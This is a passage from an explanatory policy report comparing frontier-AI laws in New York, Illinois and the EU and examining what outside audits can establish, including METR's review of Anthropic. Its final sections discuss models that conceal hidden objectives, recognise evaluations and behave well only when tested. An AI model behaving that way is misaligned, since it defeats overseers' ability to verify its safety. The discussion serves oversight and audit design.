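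Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but the signed text will never take effect because an amendment replaced the whole act. In New York, a governor can negotiate changes with the legislature when signing a bill, and legislators then pass them as a separate amendment. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces the signed text, with its $10 million fine. In the replacement, the New York State Legislature cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, dropped the release ban, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Neither version requires audits.

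Developers in New York must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their transparency reports must state how far outside evaluators were involved. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion. That seems correct, since a company can comply by describing a very small role for outsiders.

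Another bill in the New York State Legislature would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The bill does not appear to have become law by August 2026. Its definition of a verifier excludes only the developer's affiliates, so a consultant that earned most of its income from the developer would qualify.

### What New York adds to California's rules

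A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But New York requires reports for the same short list of incidents, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack in New York either.

New York has also created a specialised regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with it, name their major owners and share its running costs. This funding could help with the shortage of expertise that commenters feared in California, though the office is very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November, less than two months before the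 act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

DIGIT can write rules that strengthen New York's law without new legislation. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may consider further reporting or publication duties, such as disclosing what happened after an incident. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. Such a requirement would go well beyond reporting, so it would probably need a new law, as would compulsory audits.

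The public will learn little from the incident reports. New York exempts them from its public records law, along with developers' summaries of the risks from internal deployment. From January 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, but the act does not require it to publish the report.

DIGIT may, however, pass the reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a platform financial regulators already use. This would help states without a frontier AI law, and small offices could pool what they know about the same few companies.

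### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The Daily Herald newspaper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Five Republican senators voted against it, but the House passed it unanimously.

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic weakens the argument California's Chamber of Commerce made a year earlier, that outside audits are pointless because developers know their technology best. Their support is weaker evidence against concerns about cost, because they can afford an audit more easily than a company that has only just reached $500 million in revenue.

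The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The requirement starts two years earlier than the one California abandoned would have, and it gives new AI audit firms the legally guaranteed market that California's clause would have created.

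The Illinois audit also covers more than California's, which would have checked whether a developer followed its own framework. Illinois auditors must check compliance with the act's whole section on frameworks and disclosure, including the transparency reports, the summaries of internal deployment risks and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore compare a reassuring system card with the test results behind it.

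The auditor must report any material deviations from the act, the company's explanation for them and possible improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do the job. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework would keep a dangerous model under control, so a company with weak promises could pass every year. Illinois also omitted California's useful idea of making auditors point out passages in the framework that are too vague to check.

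The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the usual conflict of interest remains. The auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest, which lets readers judge its independence.

The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor could ask for the internal assessment of whether the model had long-range autonomy. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor who cannot take proper notes will struggle to support a critical finding.

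Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which do not yet exist for frontier AI. The first auditors will have to decide, for example, how many of a model's safety tests to examine before concluding that the company ran them properly.

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This would do more for public trust than California's 2025 clause, because people will be able to see which company failed. The California clause would have shown readers only anonymised results from all the audits combined.

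The act is less clear about how much of the audit report officials can see. It gives them access on request, but "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from the state's freedom of information law, which suggests officials might sometimes have them. If a developer can insist on redactions, the attorney general might have to sue it without reading the most important findings.

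Illinois uses California's definition of an incident and New York's 72-hour reporting period. In New York, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A slow company might argue that it had not yet made a determination. Illinois closed this possible loophole by keeping only the second starting point.

Illinois's duty to report incidents applies, with minor exceptions, only when harm has already happened, as in California. Capitol News Illinois (2026) describes the duty too broadly, as covering any incident that could cause harm.

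The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must register with the state and protect whistleblowers from that date, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Skipping an audit can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

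### The European Union's confidential reports

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. The act presumes such a risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue threshold, so the rules can apply to a small company with a large model.

Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are general, and the details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it meets its duties in another way.

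OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

The safety and security chapter requires a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and the protections against them. The developer must normally give the AI Office both documents in full, redacting only what national security law requires. The model report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it provides an interim report.

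The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, companies must publish their frameworks and system cards but send officials little more than short incident reports and summaries. The EU's approach may be better for catching a dangerous model, because a regulator can study details that a company could not safely publish. But it gives the public few reasons to trust a developer other than their trust in the regulator.

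The Code also expects qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate each model, with two exceptions:

- The model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the necessary risk assessment. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, so a much more capable model should not qualify.
- The developer searched early and publicly but could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

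The second exception is more worrying because there are few qualified evaluators and the developer judges who is qualified. A company that wants to avoid outside testing could set its requirements very high, though it would still have to explain its decision to the AI Office. The external evaluation tests a model and does not audit the company, but the AI Office can examine the company's documents itself.

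Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. Unlike the three state laws, the Code covers cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody.

The Hugging Face attack looks like such a breach, but it is debatable whether the Code applied. One of the models involved was for research and OpenAI never planned to release it, while the AI Act mainly governs models on the EU market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But OpenAI published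 that post a day after it connected its agents to the attack, well within the five-day deadline, so the complaint does not show that the company reported late.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as scheduled. According to 高, the office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix problems, and have a model withdrawn from the market. EU legislators postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

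Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, 500 times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in revenue and could be ruinous for a small one.

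On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Mätzler found the office "very cooperative" before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

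Requests for information are an early step, and the EU office may lack the staff to do much more. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect. New York's office seems to have far fewer, but the EU unit must cover more developers and may have to test the models as well as read reports about them.

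The table compares the three regimes. The EU column assumes that the developer has signed the Code.

| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
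| What officials receive | Incident reports and summaries of internal deployment risks | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Full frameworks, full model reports and incident reports |
| Who receives it | DIGIT | Emergency management agency; the attorney general also gets incident and audit reports | AI Office; national authorities may also get incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
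| Outside check | None required | Independent audit every year | External evaluation of models, with exceptions; the AI Office can also test them |
| Highest fine | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

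### How much the rules conflict

Lawyers disagree about how far state laws on frontier AI form the patchwork of conflicting rules that technology companies often complain about. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Skadden, describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

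These three laws define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly identical terms. Each requires a framework covering the same ten or so topics and lets developers use a system card as the transparency report. No law forbids anything that another requires, so a company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point.

If a large developer lost control of a model and someone was seriously injured, the developer would have to notify New York and Illinois within three days and California within 15 days. If the EU's rules applied, it would also have to notify the AI Office within 15 days. The developer would have to deal with several forms and contact points, but it would be describing the same event each time, which a company that can train a frontier model should be able to manage.

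The complaint is stronger on enforcement. A single broken promise could lead to a fine in each state, and three attorneys general might read an ambiguous framework differently. The laws could also diverge, especially if DIGIT uses its power to add reporting duties. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, and keeping track of several states' rules takes up a larger share of their staff.

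The EU's rules overlap less with the American ones. The Code requires developers to consider large-scale manipulation of people, which the states don't list as a catastrophic risk, and it covers more models because its computing threshold is lower. Companies can still combine much of the work. OpenAI, for example, wrote a single framework in 2026 to comply with both SB 53 and the Code.

States could reduce duplication by accepting compliance with other governments' requirements. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a similar safety framework as compliant if it agreed to the EU's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI asked California for a similar provision in 2025. The law Illinois enacted does not accept compliance with EU requirements, and it accepts federal rules only if they are roughly as strict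 as its own.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI, and some members tried to before any of these three laws existed. In mid-2025, a federal budget bill contained a moratorium that would have blocked states from enforcing most rules aimed specifically at AI. MultiState's legislative newsletter *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that a last-minute compromise collapsed and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

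President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also called for legislation to replace conflicting state rules with a national standard. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

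Illinois passed its law the following summer. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced the unit on 17 November 2026. New York was therefore still preparing to enforce its law nearly a year after the order. The White House accord of September 2026 does not change the states' powers, because companies' commitments under it are voluntary.

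There is a reasonable case for a single federal law. Frontier models cross state borders as soon as a company releases them, and people elsewhere had no vote on the rules that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set for the whole country. Illinois applied the same reasoning within its own borders when it barred cities from regulating frontier models. But the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with equivalent federal ones. The three states' laws conflict so little that simpler paperwork would not have justified losing them.

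New York and Illinois have both prepared for a federal standard. New York lets DIGIT accept federal incident reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own, as long as developers send the state a copy of each report. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of a larger part of its act, but only if they also require independent audits. Congress could still override the entire act, including that condition.

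## What an outside audit can establish: a 2026 proposal and METR's review of Anthropic

From 2028, auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which frontier AI does not have yet. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposed what such standards could contain. Ten months later, METR published the results of eleven weeks of research at Anthropic, which give some idea of how much of the proposal is already practical.

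The proposal has 48 authors. Three work for METR, and others come from organisations that test models, certify products or work on AI insurance. They argue that audits are urgent, and many of them would benefit from more demand for audits.

### What auditors would examine

Under the proposal, an auditor would verify a company's specific claims, such as how much computing power it used in training. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices.

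The auditor would consider four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model on purpose, for example in cyberattacks
- a model behaving in ways that nobody intended
- theft of a model or of users' data
- harm that emerges from how people live with AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm

The last of these goes well beyond the catastrophic risks that the state laws cover, and few firms could judge both a company's network security and how its product affects lonely teenagers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

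Auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power, its governance records and its staff. Each source can reveal something the others don't. For instance, records of computing power might point to a model that nobody mentioned, and meeting minutes might show that a manager overruled the safety team.

Companies will worry about leaks, and the worry is reasonable. METR's *Updates* include a notice from August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To limit the danger, the most sensitive material could go to only a few members of the audit team, who would read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly,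 but an auditor would need some way to check the summaries, especially if the company's own model wrote them.

Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, review again after a major release or serious incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes fastest. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would cover only the slow-changing matters well.

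There is some evidence that outside scrutiny reduces risk directly. The British and American government institutes that test AI models have found safety problems before release, and developers then addressed them. But these problems were in particular models, and much of an audit would examine the company itself.

### Four levels of assurance

A two-week look at a company's documents and a year-long investigation can both be called audits, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can vouch mainly for one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out that the company deceived it about anything important.

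Suppose a company promises to test every model for dangerous biology skills before its staff start using it. The table sketches what a reader might learn about that promise from an audit at each level.

| Level | What the auditor might do | What a reader could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Study the test results for one model and run a few more tests | The company probably tested this model, if its records are honest | The best current practice |
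| AAL-2 | Also compare internal records on several models and interview staff | The company probably keeps the promise in general, but could have hidden an exception | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Also check most records at their source instead of accepting copies | The company would have had great difficulty hiding an untested model | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Also account for the company's computing power, to look for undisclosed models | The company has no significant untested model, even if it wanted to hide one | Not yet feasible |

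AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for frontier AI in general, so at first most companies would only have to match what the best companies already do. This is a modest start, and readers would still have to rely on the company's honesty. A clear label would make that plain to readers who know what the label means, but many people will probably hear only that somebody audited the company.

### What a pass is worth

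An auditor's approval means little if nearly every company gets it. In a hypothetical example, 20 out of 100 companies breach their safety frameworks, so a reader who knows nothing else should put the chance that a given company is in breach at 20%. Two auditors each pass 95% of the companies that comply. The lenient one also passes 80% of the companies in breach, perhaps because it wants their business next year, while the strict one passes only 20%.

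| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Complying companies that pass, out of 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Breaching companies that pass, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| All companies that pass | 92 | 80 |
| Chance that a company is in breach if it passes | 17% | 5% |
| Chance that a company is in breach if it fails | 50% | 80% |

A pass from the lenient auditor lowers the estimated chance that a company is in breach only from 20% to about 17%, while a pass from the strict auditor lowers it to 5%. Both auditors pass complying companies at the same rate, so the difference comes entirely from how often they pass companies in breach.

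Let b be the share of companies in breach, p the share of complying companies that pass the audit, and q the share of breaching companies that pass. A company that passes is in breach with probability bq / (bq + (1 − b)p). If q equals p, this probability is b, the same as before the audit, so the reader has learned nothing from it.

Readers often cannot tell whether a company has hired a strict or a lenient auditor. If they think the two are equally likely, they should put the chance of a breach after a pass at about 12%. A careful company with a strict auditor then gets less credit than it deserves, and a company with a lenient auditor gets more. Careful companies therefore have their own reason to want rules on auditor independence.

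Brundage and colleagues propose several such rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. There is field evidence from other industries that such dependence makes auditors more lenient. An "auditor of auditors" would hold audit firms to account and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

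Under these rules, a company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Correction and influence may be hard to separate in practice, for example when a company says the auditor has misread a test result.

Independence alone does not make an auditor strict. Even an honest auditor that sees only what the company chooses to show might also pass 80% of the companies in breach, because it never sees evidence of the breach.

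### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access than that when it studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The question matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards, or outsiders, can catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

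METR's review ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or a little over half a year of one person's work in total. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies measure and bill model use. METR used most of them to analyse data.

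*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

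METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. With the internal models included, a lasting acceleration looks more likely, and outsiders could not have learned this from system cards.

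The true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

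Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a very uncertain judgement.

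The interviews helped explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. As Brinsa points out, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may then produce nothing useful.

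### What Anthropic had told the public

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in May 2026, when it reviewed the relevant part of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

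METR wrote that, without other evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The case shows that reviewers can be useful even when they agree with a company. Readers who relied on the February report alone would have reached the right conclusion through weak reasoning, which might have misled them about a later model.

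By August Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research, perhaps in response to METR's criticism, and had issued a new risk report. METR received both the public and private versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

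In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

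The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below two. But it presented a close and uncertain judgement as a plain "not yet", and nobody could have noticed without seeing the private version. Auditors ought to find this kind of discrepancy, and Illinois's auditors will be able to look for it.

The wording also mattered in practice because Anthropic promises, in its scaling policy, a full public review by outsiders in some cases where a model can dramatically speed up AI research. The company was therefore judging for itself whether it had reached a point where such a review might be required. To its credit, it let METR examine that judgement anyway.

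Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have already been crossed. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. METR's findings may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic might have been about to make it anyway.

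### Redactions and control over publication

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but they don't know how thoroughly it looked for one.

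Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable safety argument for anyone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast. It also matches the company's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

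METR had some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's control over METR's publications has varied a good deal. In September, METR (2026) published a short summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) commented on another part of the August risk report. That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms.

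| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary before METR approved it |
| Review of the misalignment section (October) | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact anything; redacted nothing |
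| Acceleration assessment (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Six-person team at Anthropic (announced in October) | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |

The newest terms are the best for readers. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. But the categories of information that Anthropic may redact include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of models. If Anthropic interprets the last category broadly, it could still withhold much of what it withheld in November.

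Some people doubt that expert judgement can replace public evidence at all. Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that a field in this state can hardly develop safety standards if everybody has to rely on opaque judgement.

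Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, start from the problem that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Their argument works best where methods are settled. An accountant can keep a client's books private because the accounting rules are public and other accountants would apply them in much the same way. METR had no such rules for measuring the acceleration of research. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so other researchers had good reason to want the data.

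One possible compromise is to show officials the full evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audit reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would presumably get legislators the evidence, but issuing one every year would be clumsy.

### How far this was an audit

METR's review had several features of a good audit as the January proposal describes it. METR chose its own methods, accepted no payment, used a lot of non-public information and reached a conclusion that was somewhat awkward for the company. The review probably falls between the proposal's two lower assurance levels. METR had deeper access than in most earlier evaluations, but it examined one question, not the company as a whole.

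The biggest difference is the review's narrow scope. METR did not set out to check Anthropic's information security, its protections against misuse or whether it had followed its scaling policy in general, so the review took correspondingly little work. If a real audit took ten times as much work, it would take about five people a year. That seems manageable for a handful of developers, even given the shortage of auditors that critics pointed to in California in 2025.

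METR also depended on Anthropic's honesty. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores for unreleased models, and METR did not run those models to check them. Nothing suggests that any scores were false, and a company trying to look safer probably would not have invited METR to find an acceleration. But the review does not rule out the possibility that Anthropic hid a model.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison only partly fits, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR's team is there by Anthropic's choice.

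Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR looks financially secure, as it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its operational independence is less clear, because it could not do much of its work without the access and tokens it says it has received from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if it never softens a finding.

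METR also published its view of the 15 July models late, almost four months after that date. If Anthropic really is working at twice its earlier pace, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months. The embedded team might shorten the delay.

Others cannot easily repeat the work either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who has a similar concern and thinks that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

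News coverage can leave out the uncertainty that an auditor carefully expresses. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, without giving METR's range or mentioning well-specified tasks.

### What tests of behaviour cannot verify

Better access would still leave a technical problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour, however well designed, cannot establish some of the most important safety claims.

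Tests work well for showing that a model can do something, because a single success is enough. They can also measure bias and how reliably a model handles a specified kind of input. They work less well when a company claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive, because a model that conceals its objective during a test produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

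The earlier arithmetic applies here. If models with a hidden objective pass a test as often as models without one, q equals p. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden objective before the test should still think so afterwards, even if the tester was perfectly independent.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. By this definition, METR's main finding is also fragile because of the redactions.

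They also compare 21 laws, bills and policies by the access each seems to presume and the access independent evaluators actually get, and they put SB 53 in their worst category. This seems too harsh, since SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe and follow their procedures, which an auditor can check with ordinary documents. Their criticism fits better when a company concludes that its models are safe.

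Anthropic draws such a conclusion in its August risk report, where one of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term refers roughly to dangerous aims that affect a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments, each for a weaker conclusion. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also based on its assessment of the current ones. Its experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble and its analysis of the training it actually used each support the judgement "somewhat unlikely".

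Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If models had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, Anthropic's experience with the earlier models and its assessment of the current ones could both be misleading. The company lists this among the report's limitations. Its case depends heavily on the claim that is hardest to test, because it is less confident about what would happen if that claim were wrong and rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

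Models now suspect very often that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own audit, a belief that the model was being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs that the model recognises evaluations.

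These figures do not show that the models behave worse when nobody is testing them. If a model suspected a test just as often during real work, its behaviour in tests would still be a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour, but good test results mean much less if it can distinguish tests from real work.

### Looking beyond the tests

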